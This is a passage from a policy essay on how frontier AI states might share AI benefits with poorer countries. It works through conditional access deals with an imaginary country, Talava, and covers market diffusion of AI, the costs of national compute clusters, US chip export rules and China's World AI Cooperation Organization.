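*S* is the value of the cooperation, and *q* is the chance that the recipient fails to deliver it. *M* covers other gains, such as new customers or diplomatic support. *K* is the cost of supplying the benefit, and *D* is the expected harm from misuse, theft or a stronger rival. The giver must also have no cheaper way to get the same cooperation. Letting more people use an existing model costs much less than building one, so *K* can be well below *B*, which often leaves room for a deal.

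Suppose a frontier state offers Talava subsidised access to its models in return for port inspections. The figures here are invented and annual. The access is worth $100 million to Talava and costs the frontier state $60 million. Talava thinks there is a 20% chance that the frontier state will withdraw the access. Inspections cost Talava $40 million, but they also reduce smuggling, which gives Talava a safety benefit worth $5 million. A rival frontier state offers chips and training worth $30 million if Talava turns down the first offer.

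For the frontier state, full inspections would be worth $250 million. It expects a fifth of that value to be lost through missed or bribed inspections, which leaves $200 million. Against this it sets the $60 million cost and $20 million for possible misuse, so the deal is well worth offering. Whether Talava accepts depends on the circumstances:

| Situation | Value of joining ($ million) | Cost plus rival offer ($ million) | Talava's choice |
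|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 80 + 5 = 85 | 40 + 30 = 70 | Joins |
| The rival raises its offer to 50 | 80 + 5 = 85 | 40 + 50 = 90 | Declines |
| Talava puts the chance of withdrawal at 40% | 60 + 5 = 65 | 40 + 30 = 70 | Declines |
| Losing access later would also cost Talava 100 | 80 + 5 − 20 = 65 | 40 + 30 = 70 | Declines |

The last row represents dependence. If Talava's hospitals and tax office come to rely on the models, a sudden cut-off could leave the country worse off than if it had never had them. Dennis and colleagues raise this concern. The basic formula leaves this out because it treats withdrawal as getting nothing.

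The frontier state can beat a better rival offer by paying more. In the second row, a package worth $110 million would be enough, and it would cost $66 million to supply if costs rose in proportion. Paying more can also make up for a modest loss of trust, but not for a severe one. If Talava thought withdrawal 80% likely, it would want a package worth more than $325 million. This would cost the frontier state at least $195 million, and the risk of misuse would bring the total to $215 million, more than the $200 million at which it values the inspections. The deal would fail even if the frontier state intended to keep its word.

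### Whether a leading state would keep its word

One reason for doubt is that a new government can reverse its predecessor's policy. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule on the export of advanced chips and model parameters. The rule put the world's countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It was due to take effect on May 15, but before then the new Trump administration signalled that it would repeal it. Any government in the middle group that had planned its data centres around the rule would have had to revise those plans.

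A more serious problem arises if AI gives one state a decisive lead. States usually keep promises they would rather break because others could retaliate or refuse to deal with them again. A state whose AI had brought it enormous wealth, new weapons and protection against nuclear attack would have much less to fear from retaliation and less need for future deals. It could stop paying whenever it liked. Other governments can foresee this, so they may reject an agreement today that both sides would prefer to no agreement.

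The formula understates the difficulty because it treats the size of the benefit and the chance of withdrawal as unrelated. The gains would be largest if AI became extremely powerful, which is also when the leading state could most easily keep them all. A promise of 5% of very large future gains may therefore be worth less to Talava than a modest sum paid this year.

The giver also has reason to distrust the recipient. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the pact and keep the chips or model parameters it had received, so he wants benefits that are useful to members but of little help to defectors. API access meets this condition because the supplier can switch it off, but that also makes Talava doubt the offer. Cash has the opposite problem because Talava could keep what it had already received and stop inspecting.

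Moving in stages can reduce the risk to both sides. Talava might begin by inspecting one terminal in return for limited access, and each side would do more once the other had done its part. China could pause an AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke its promises. Small steps show how a government behaves when it would gain little by cheating, but they are poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead. A paused programme also offers less protection over time, because after two years it might be too far behind to matter.

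A treaty is generally harder for a new president to abandon than an export rule. It can also let an international body inspect and publicly report who has broken the terms, which makes cheating less attractive to a government that still cares about its reputation. But if a state were too powerful for the rest of the world combined to threaten, no court could force it to pay. Treaties also depend on governments to police themselves, and O'Keefe notes that some may be tempted to go easy on their leading AI companies for national security reasons.

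In escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable that a government loses if it breaks the agreement. The frontier state could deposit $180 million, the cost of three years' access, which would go to Talava if the access stopped without good cause. This works when the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating and the depositor cannot control the third party. Both conditions seem achievable for a port agreement. But no deposit could outweigh the rewards of world dominance, and nobody can deposit next year's model before it exists.

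An agreement might also need no outside enforcer if both sides always gained more by keeping it than by breaking it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology while the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a close rival has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to share its discoveries. If the model is roughly right, the United States and China may have only a limited time to strike such a deal.

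### The objection that conditions are coercive

Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could use benefit sharing to force poorer countries into bad deals. A frontier state could restrict a technology that those countries would otherwise have obtained through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could begin with generous terms, wait until a country depended on its systems, and then threaten to withdraw access. Safety conditions can also preserve inequality, whatever their purpose. Dennis and colleagues mention the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose restrictions many countries accepted for security and have increasingly come to resent.

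Defenders of conditional benefits can reply that an offer gives a country an extra choice. If Talava can refuse and be no worse off than before, nobody has forced it to do anything. Talava also gains from the safety rules, and an AI disaster might hurt poor countries most because they have less money to respond with. A frontier state would probably offer less if it could not attach conditions.

This reply is convincing for a benefit that Talava would not otherwise have had, but it does not cover a threat to take away something Talava already has. Suppose Talavan companies buy foreign chips that bring the country $60 million a year in value, and the frontier state threatens to stop the sales unless Talava inspects its port. If Talava agrees, it pays $40 million for inspections and gains $5 million in safety, which leaves it with $25 million. If it refuses and has no other supplier, it gets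 nothing. Talava will therefore sign, even though the agreement leaves it $35 million worse off than before the threat. A country's agreement to a deal does not prove that the deal was fair.

A rival offer of $30 million from the other frontier state would protect Talava here, because Talava would then do better to refuse. Competition between frontier states therefore makes small countries harder to coerce, but it also makes their cooperation on safety harder to buy.

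Some threats are still justified. The United States may keep unsafe foreign airlines out of its airports, and a chip maker's government may refuse to supply a port that smugglers control. The danger justifies these restrictions, so they should be no broader than it requires. A ban on chip shipments through an uninspected port would meet this standard. The broadest import ban that Trager and colleagues describe is much harder to justify. It could exclude ordinary goods because a company somewhere in the supply chain had used AI from an uncertified country.

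A country that depends on access needs a different safeguard, because a frontier state can later use terms that were fair at the start to pressure it. The agreement could list the only grounds for withdrawing access, such as a failure to inspect the port, and require long notice. An independent panel would have to decide whether Talava had broken the terms. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain powerful members when they coordinate export controls, and recipients would need at least as much protection when a frontier state threatens to cut them off.

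## The view that markets will spread the gains

Bargains like these assume that Talava, the imaginary country in the examples, would get much less from AI without a transfer. Some people doubt this because they expect companies to find it profitable to sell AI or give it away almost everywhere. Transfers would then be redundant, and taxing AI companies to fund them could slow the progress that poor countries need most.

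On this view, a company with a finished model can serve one more customer at little cost. It doesn't have to build a factory in Talava or ship anything there, so any customer who covers the running cost is worth having, as long as low prices in Talava don't force the company to cut its prices elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues, who present this argument without fully endorsing it, add that poorer countries have growing populations and rising incomes, which makes them increasingly important markets. By early 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were on sale in most countries, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2.

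Customers also gain whatever a service is worth to them beyond its price. If an AI tool that identifies crop diseases saves a Talavan farmer $50 a year and costs $5, the farmer gains $45, and the company's profit is only part of the $5. The location of AI profits is therefore a poor guide to who benefits from AI. The farmer's gain depends on competition, though, since a company with no rivals could charge nearly $50.

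### The falling price of a given ability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which they estimate is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

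Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, a country that waits six months pays almost 90% less. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that the leading companies' own models are becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so low prices may not depend on rivals giving their models away.

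The best models available at any time have not become much cheaper, however. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a million tokens in and a million out, cost about $18, or 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. In October 2026, the same amount of text cost $12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and $24 with Claude Opus 5.5, at the prices in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The newer models are far more capable, but an Ethiopian who wants something close to the best still pays a large part of an average income.

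Someone satisfied with the older level of ability does much better. If its price fell 13-fold a year, $18 worth of work would cost about 11 cents two years later, and even at the slower rate it would cost about 80 cents. A two-year-old level of ability is good enough for a farmer asking about potato blight, but a Talavan software firm bidding against an American one probably needs something newer.

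Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, adds that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy that could end. This worry is reasonable for the newest services but weaker for older abilities, because many companies can compete to run the same open-weight model.

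### The delay before open-weight models catch up

How long countries must wait for a free equivalent of the best model depends on what they want it for. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the delay was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Kimi's delay was 64 days when its parameters came out in November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar averages of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

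In cybersecurity the delay is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a delay of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

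Published test scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

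For most purposes, a delay of three months or even ten is short compared with the years many medicines have taken to reach poor countries. The delay matters more when someone is working against the user. For example, a Talavan bank with a six-month-old model may have to defend itself against a criminal with a new one. Free models help criminals too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

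Users still have to pay for chips and electricity, but a given level of ability needs less hardware over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Users also have some protection against being cut off, because a developer that stops publishing new models cannot take back the copies people already have.

All this weakens the strategic case for sharing, because the better markets spread AI, the less safety cooperation a frontier state can get in return for ordinary access. In the port example, subsidised access to a frontier state's models was worth $100 million a year to Talava. If Talava can download a model that is three months behind, the offer is worth only what Talava gains from having the newer model, plus any savings on running costs.

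### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in each period. It adjusts anonymised data on the use of its own products for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, and the second-quarter figures from *微软报告* ("Microsoft report"), published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026). Microsoft's "Global North" consists mainly of advanced economies and its "Global South" of emerging ones. The last two columns are calculated from Microsoft's figures.

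| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, percentage points | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI use grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South over the year, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Microsoft concludes that the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points. The stable ratio is still disappointing for the market view. The price of a given ability was falling about 13-fold a year at the time, so if price were the main obstacle, the South should have gained on the North.

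Figures for individual countries give this view more support. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, yet it ranked 21st for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33%. Singapore reached 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%. A country doesn't need to build frontier AI for its people to use it widely. But these are all rich countries, and in Thailand the share was 13.4%, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

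Microsoft's measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as a programmer who uses one all day, so it can't show whether AI users in poorer countries get as much out of it as those in richer ones.

### What holds use back

Microsoft attributes the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries to unequal internet access, digital skills and electricity, according to Arab News's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Models have also tended to work better in English than in other languages. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also cites shortages of local data and weak management and institutions.

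Markets seem able to deal with much of the language problem. Twelve of the 15 fastest-growing markets in early 2026 were in Asia, which Microsoft attributed partly to better performance in Asian languages, according to Digital Today. Companies have good reason to improve their models' Japanese or Korean, but much less reason to work on a language whose few speakers are poor. Those speakers may have to wait until general improvements reach them or a government or charity pays for the work.

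Skills are a harder problem, although a tool that people can talk to requires less training than most software. The World Bank recommends what it calls "small AI", affordable tools that do one task and suit local languages and needs. A private firm could build such tools on an open-weight model without help from any frontier state. But the firm would still need customers who can pay, and clinics and schools often can't.

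Cheaper AI does little for a village without power or an internet connection. Mobile phones spread quickly in poor countries through ordinary commerce, because companies could put up masts without running a wire to every house, and customers could buy second-hand handsets and add credit a few cents at a time. Electricity has spread much more slowly, because power lines are expensive and people who use little electricity don't pay enough to cover the cost of connecting them. More than a century after the first public power stations opened, hundreds of millions of people, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, still have no electricity at home.

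AI can spread as mobile phones did, at least among people who already own one. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI in under three years, a faster start than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone had. AI spread that fast largely because these earlier technologies were already in place. People without electricity or an internet connection cannot use AI until they have both.

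Defenders of markets can answer that this is a reason to pay for power lines, which would be worth building even without AI. They are right that guaranteed access to a model would be nearly useless to someone with no electricity. But that means some of the money transferred should go to infrastructure, not that transfers are redundant. Dennis and colleagues consider funding infrastructure one of the most promising and least risky forms of benefit sharing.

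### Exporting American AI

Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials see access to American AI abroad as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for sale to particular countries. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and other financing help, but the exports must still comply with American controls on sensitive technology.

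The programme is market-led in that companies design the packages and foreign customers pay for them. Public finance could make a data centre affordable in a country that private lenders consider too risky. But a loan has to be repaid, and the order does not give buyers a share of profits or a right to continued supply. A country that buys everything from one group of companies may also find it hard to switch. Its best protection is competition from China for the same customers, which should keep prices down and terms reasonable.

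The programme has not visibly changed the pattern of AI use so far, and the gap between North and South was slightly wider in mid-2026 than before the order. This is weak evidence that the programme has failed, because the figures cover AI from every supplier and large data centres take years to plan and build. The order's main purpose is to win markets for American companies, and the programme could achieve that even if they sold mostly to the Gulf states and Asia's richer economies.

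### Customers without a share

Using AI cheaply doesn't make anyone a part-owner of it. If Talavans spend $200 million a year on foreign AI services, the profit goes to foreign shareholders, and Talava's government may collect little tax on it. Supporters of the market view can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that Talava doesn't own any phone makers either, and phones have still made its people better off. If AI raises farmers' incomes, the government can tax those incomes.

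That answer works less well when the same technology removes income that the government used to tax. It also does nothing for the people who lost that income. A former office worker in Talava can use a cheap chatbot, but it may be worth $100 a year to her, while her job was worth thousands. People benefit from low prices according to how much they use AI, so any match with what they lost is a coincidence. Low prices come closer to meeting the claim from shared knowledge, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think ordinary sales could satisfy.

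### Whether taxing AI would hurt the poor

Some opponents think transfers would do harm. Chips and money are limited, so whatever goes to other countries is not available to the leading developers. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that diverting these resources could delay advances in health care, education and economic growth that would be especially valuable to developing countries.

How serious this is depends on the length of the delay. Suppose AI's contribution to Talava's economy will eventually level off at $600 million a year, and a levy on AI companies makes all of it arrive one month late. Talava loses one month of the final amount, a one-time loss of $50 million. If the levy pays Talava $20 million a year, it makes up that loss in two and a half years. A two-year delay would cost $1.2 billion, which the levy would take 60 years to make up. Money is also an incomplete measure of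 the loss if a malaria cure arrives late, because later payments don't help the people who die in the meantime.

How much a tax slows AI development therefore depends heavily on its design. A tax on every chip raises the cost of research directly. A modest tax on very large profits, collected after a company deducts its costs, should discourage much less investment, although investors who expect it will put in somewhat less. Giving away chips that developers would otherwise use for training is closer to a chip tax in its effect. Dennis and colleagues point out that some people would welcome a delay because it would leave more time to develop safety measures and rules.

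## The view that countries need their own computing capacity

Some people think that money and subscriptions are the wrong things to share, and that a country needs chips, models and engineers under its own control so that it can build, adapt and inspect AI itself. Even with cheap chatbots and generous payments, Talava, the imaginary country in the examples, would still be a customer. Its government could not find out why a foreign model gave one answer and not another, alter the model without the developer's permission, or keep it running if the developer's home government objected.

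### The argument from self-determination

A country's people should be able to decide how their courts, schools and welfare offices work. As these institutions come to rely on AI, whoever controls the model makes some of those decisions. Suppose Talava's tax office uses a foreign model to choose which returns to audit. The developer updates the model, and the office starts auditing twice as many market traders. Officials can't tell whether the new version is better at finding fraud or worse at reading the traders' dialect. They can complain or change supplier, but only the developer can correct the model, and Talavan voters have no power to remove the people who run the developer.

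This argument applies even to countries that are not poor and have lost nothing. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports that Saurabh Garg, an Indian official who led a working group on sharing AI resources for India's AI summit in February 2026, found that most countries wanted agency in AI as well as access to it. Fairly rich countries share this concern. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests.

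The other fear is that a country could lose its access to AI. Bioni and colleagues call this access "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can restrict it and a war or natural disaster could interrupt it. A supplier may not have to make a threat to influence a government. If Talava's hospitals would stop working without an American model, its government might quietly drop a tax on American companies. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination, and he argues that even a servant with a kind master is dominated, because the servant is still at the master's mercy.

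Countries also depend on foreign aircraft and medicines, and few people think that every country should make its own. But an airline can keep flying its aircraft for some time after the manufacturer stops selling to it, whereas a developer can end access to a model on the day it decides to. AI can also be used to make government decisions, such as whom to audit. The case for domestic computing capacity is therefore strong for courts, tax offices, health records and defence, but weak for a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements. Talava may need much less computing capacity of its own than its whole economy uses.

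### What a national cluster costs

Some governments are spending heavily. India's AI mission aims to provide more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the United Arab Emirates' spending since 2024 at about $148 billion, on a programme that includes open-weight models and plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus.

Talava would build something far smaller. Suppose it buys 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 125 servers of eight chips each. At the prices dealers typically advertised in 2025, about $300,000 per server, these cost $37.5 million. Assume networking and storage add $7.5 million and a building with power and cooling costs $15 million. If the equipment lasts five years and the building 15, that is $10 million a year. Each server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so with cooling the cluster needs about 2 megawatts, and electricity at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour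 costs roughly $2 million a year. With another $3 million for staff and repairs, the total is $15 million a year, before interest on any loan.

The cost of an hour's work on one chip depends mostly on how busy the cluster is:

| Share of time in use | Chip-hours used per year | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.9 million | $1.90 |
| 60% | 5.3 million | $2.85 |
| 20% | 1.8 million | $8.60 |

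Specialist cloud companies rented out the same chip for about $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. At $2.50, owning chips saves Talava money only if they are busy more than two-thirds of the time. Martin Tisné, the founder of the public-interest group Current AI, warns that countries without suitable data, models or skills may end up with "white elephant" data centres. The last row shows how expensive that would be. Governments should also be careful about advice from companies that stand to profit from it. In September 2026 the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, told G20 ministers that AI was essential infrastructure, according to CNA's *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centres, but split on risk* (2026).

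Chips also lose value quickly. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023. A government that bought a cluster then to save money would have seen the market price fall below its own costs. Owning chips does give a country more protection if prices rise or cloud companies run short, and Talava should judge the cost of that protection as it would an insurance premium.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s could not train a frontier model. At 40% of its top speed, it would need about ten months to perform 10^25 calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It could, however, adapt existing models and run them for ministries, hospitals and universities.

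### Sharing chips between countries

Several countries sharing one cluster could keep it busy more easily than each could fill its own. Shikoh Gitau, who runs a Kenyan AI company, estimates that Africa needs 2.5 million chip-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. Fewer than 500 H100s, in use 60% of the time, could supply all 2.5 million hours, and renting the same amount would cost about $6 million a year. The estimate is surprisingly low, presumably because it counts what researchers and young companies could use now, and demand would grow if they had more chips. But it suggests that a modest regional pool could help substantially, and that 50 national clusters would mostly stand idle.

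Fabro Steibel, who heads the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes a "Gavi for AI", modelled on the vaccine alliance. One group would raise and account for the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it. Brazil has only 0.2% of the world's computing power, according to figures he cites in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), but he doesn't think every country needs its own computing capacity. At the same meeting, a Canadian official described a $10 million commitment, made with Britain, to an "equal compute network". That would rent 4 million chip-hours at $2.50 each. The UN has proposed a global AI fund, which could pay for more computing power.

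India has proposed a platform called MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure). Countries could use it to share computing power, data and models, and could adapt it to their own needs. Participation would be voluntary and non-binding, so joining should be easy, but Talava would gain no right to anyone's chips.

Shaun Seow, who leads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, thinks sharing compute between India and Indonesia is impractical because signals take 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between them. That delay would matter for a single training run spread over both countries, but much less for a researcher in Jakarta who sends a whole job to a data centre in Mumbai and collects the result the next day. He also objects that many countries require sensitive data to stay within their borders, which is harder to answer.

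Europe's experience suggests that organising a shared pool of computing capacity is harder than connecting the machines. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, already combines AI chips from seven sites. But *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026) reports few clear uses that require sharing across borders, and no lasting business model for paying when researchers in one country use another's machines. Governments with less money and less history of working together will probably find this at least as difficult.

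A regional pool also gives its host some of the power that Talava fears in a frontier state. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes compute as "trivial to meter and to deny", so an owner can easily exclude others. The World Economic Forum (2026) wants the partners in a shared data centre to agree in advance whose law applies, who may enter the building, how auditors will check it and how a partner can leave. Spreading the chips over several countries would also help, because no single host could then cut off all the others.

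Bioni and colleagues propose that the G7 begin with a shared cluster for public-interest research. Once the partners trusted one another, they would fund joint research and eventually build frontier models together. The United States belongs to the G7, and its signature would make a guarantee of access much more valuable, but it needs the partnership less than any other member does.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a coalition of countries outside the United States and China could still afford to train a frontier model, but that the opportunity is closing. As evidence, it reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. That figure overstates the coalition's strength because it includes people who left those countries to work for American companies.

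### Adapting models and training people

A country can have some control over a model without training one from scratch. Engineers can download an open-weight model and continue training it on, say, Talavan court judgments, so that it handles local law and language better. For a small model, this may take several days on a few chips. Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to move public money from large general-purpose models, which they consider a poor fit for many government tasks, to lighter open models for health, justice and education.

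Open parameters let Talava test a model as much as it likes and refuse updates, but they don't reveal what data the developer used. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus, a public model released in 2025, went further by documenting its training data and methods. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) praises Apertus as a new kind of international cooperation, based on shared infrastructure instead of long treaty negotiations. Publicly funded models like Apertus are easier to inspect than most commercial ones, though usually less capable.

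The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is testing another way to reduce dependence. In August 2026 it announced pilots with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss-based organisation whose technology runs software across many separately owned machines. UNDP planned to choose five countries, probably in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and each would propose a problem to solve. *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one possible project would use AI to analyse scans from about 200,000 patients while the government kept control of the data. Pakistan already has several applications running on DFINITY's technology.

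DFINITY's founder, Dominic Williams, warns that a country would "grind to a halt" if someone used a "kill switch" on its cloud and AI services. He is promoting an alternative, but the danger is real for a government that keeps everything with one provider. UNDP plans to judge the pilots on criteria such as cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding. It should also disconnect a foreign supplier to test whether the applications keep working, since the governments taking part worry about being cut off.

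Gitau ranks Nigeria first in Africa for compute demand because of its many internet users and strong online commerce, but finds it less ready for investment because of its weak power supply and institutions. Computing capacity also requires skilled people. Training engineers is cheap compared with building data centres, and their skills remain useful after the chips wear out. But engineers may emigrate, so Talava would also need jobs for them.

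### How American rules limit purchases

American export rules cover nearly all the best AI chips, including many made abroad. The law firm Perkins Coie calculated in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that the tiered rule of January 2025 gave each country in the large middle group a quota of about 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances. India was in the middle group, and its public programme alone would have used about three-quarters of the basic quota if every chip had counted towards it.

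Some purchases fell outside the quota. A buyer could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, so the rule would not have stopped Talava's cluster. Companies that wanted far more could apply for special status. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they had to make security commitments that the United States could verify and promise not to use the chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. Many Talavans might welcome that promise, but they would have had no say in the terms.

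When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions and export controls. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reported that one draft replacement offered a simpler process for orders of up to 1,000 advanced chips but would have required the largest buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew its planned replacement from White House review on March 13, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

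The rule now in force took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally abolished most of the tiered system, including the country quotas. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes. Exporters again need licences for several older groups of restricted countries, including those under American arms embargoes, and now also need them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary judged that these five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips going elsewhere, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Sales to American-owned users there can avoid the licence requirement, so an American cloud company in Brazil may get chips more easily than a Brazilian one.

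The rule also restricts what owners do with their chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. At Perkins Coie's conversion rate, the limit is about 760 high-end chips. Talava could own 1,000 H100s but could not rent 800 of them to a Chinese company without American permission, even if it decided to rent them out only after delivery. The restriction matters if a cluster must stay in heavy use to cover its costs.

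Critics of national clusters can reasonably ask how much independence a country gains by buying chips on another government's terms. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes between having AI chips on a country's territory, owning the data centres and controlling the supply of chips. Hardly any country has all three. Even the United Arab Emirates, despite its heavy spending, depends on American chips and has had to accept export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

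But chips that Talava already has would keep working for years after an embargo, giving it time to look for another supplier. Access through an API might end overnight. This advantage would disappear if manufacturers built in a way to disable chips remotely. A 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, a think-tank network that advised the G20, therefore recommended that governments rule out remote hardware controls unless all of them agreed. Safety advocates may want such controls to enforce a treaty or stop smuggling, so the two aims conflict.

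### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China presents itself as a partner for countries that don't want to depend on the United States. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). These account for 28 of the 29, so nearly all of Europe and the Americas stayed out.

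The United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for cooperation on chips, minerals, energy and supply chains. It had 24 signatories by mid-2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The paper argues that countries turn to Washington by default because they have built no framework of their own.

WAICO's stated aims are broad. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, under the founding agreement, WAICO will promote international cooperation and global governance and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese state agency's account mentions no supply of chips, no guaranteed access to models and no fund, nor any inspections, safety standards or limits on dealing with the United States. Members make undemanding commitments to consultation and to the purposes of the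 UN Charter.

The most specific offer came from President Xi Jinping, who promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year for countries with most of the world's population. For now, WAICO's main attraction may be the chance to help make the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Because China proposed WAICO and hosts it in Shanghai, the organisation will still have to show that its smaller members can outvote or at least restrain China.

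Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO in July and came under the new American licence requirement in November. The Commerce Department cited smuggling risk, and it imposed the same requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. But other governments may suspect a connection with WAICO membership, and a country that wants both Chinese training and American chips has reason to be cautious.

### Better uses for the money

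Vilas Dhar, who leads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds AI projects, asks whether developing countries should put compute ahead of basic needs such as energy. Talava's cluster would use 2 megawatts, enough to supply about 17,000 homes that each used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If the country is short of electricity, losing that supply for homes may harm it more than spending the $15 million.

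This objection is convincing against a large cluster built for prestige, but weaker against a small reserve for essential services. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes Japan's approach as "selective fallback", with domestic models and compute for particular purposes. Talava could similarly rent foreign AI for everyday work and keep about 100 chips, with a downloaded model, ready to support its hospitals and tax office in an emergency. On the figures above, this would cost perhaps $2 million a year, and Talava's universities could use the chips between emergencies.

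## Which countries could lose, and how much

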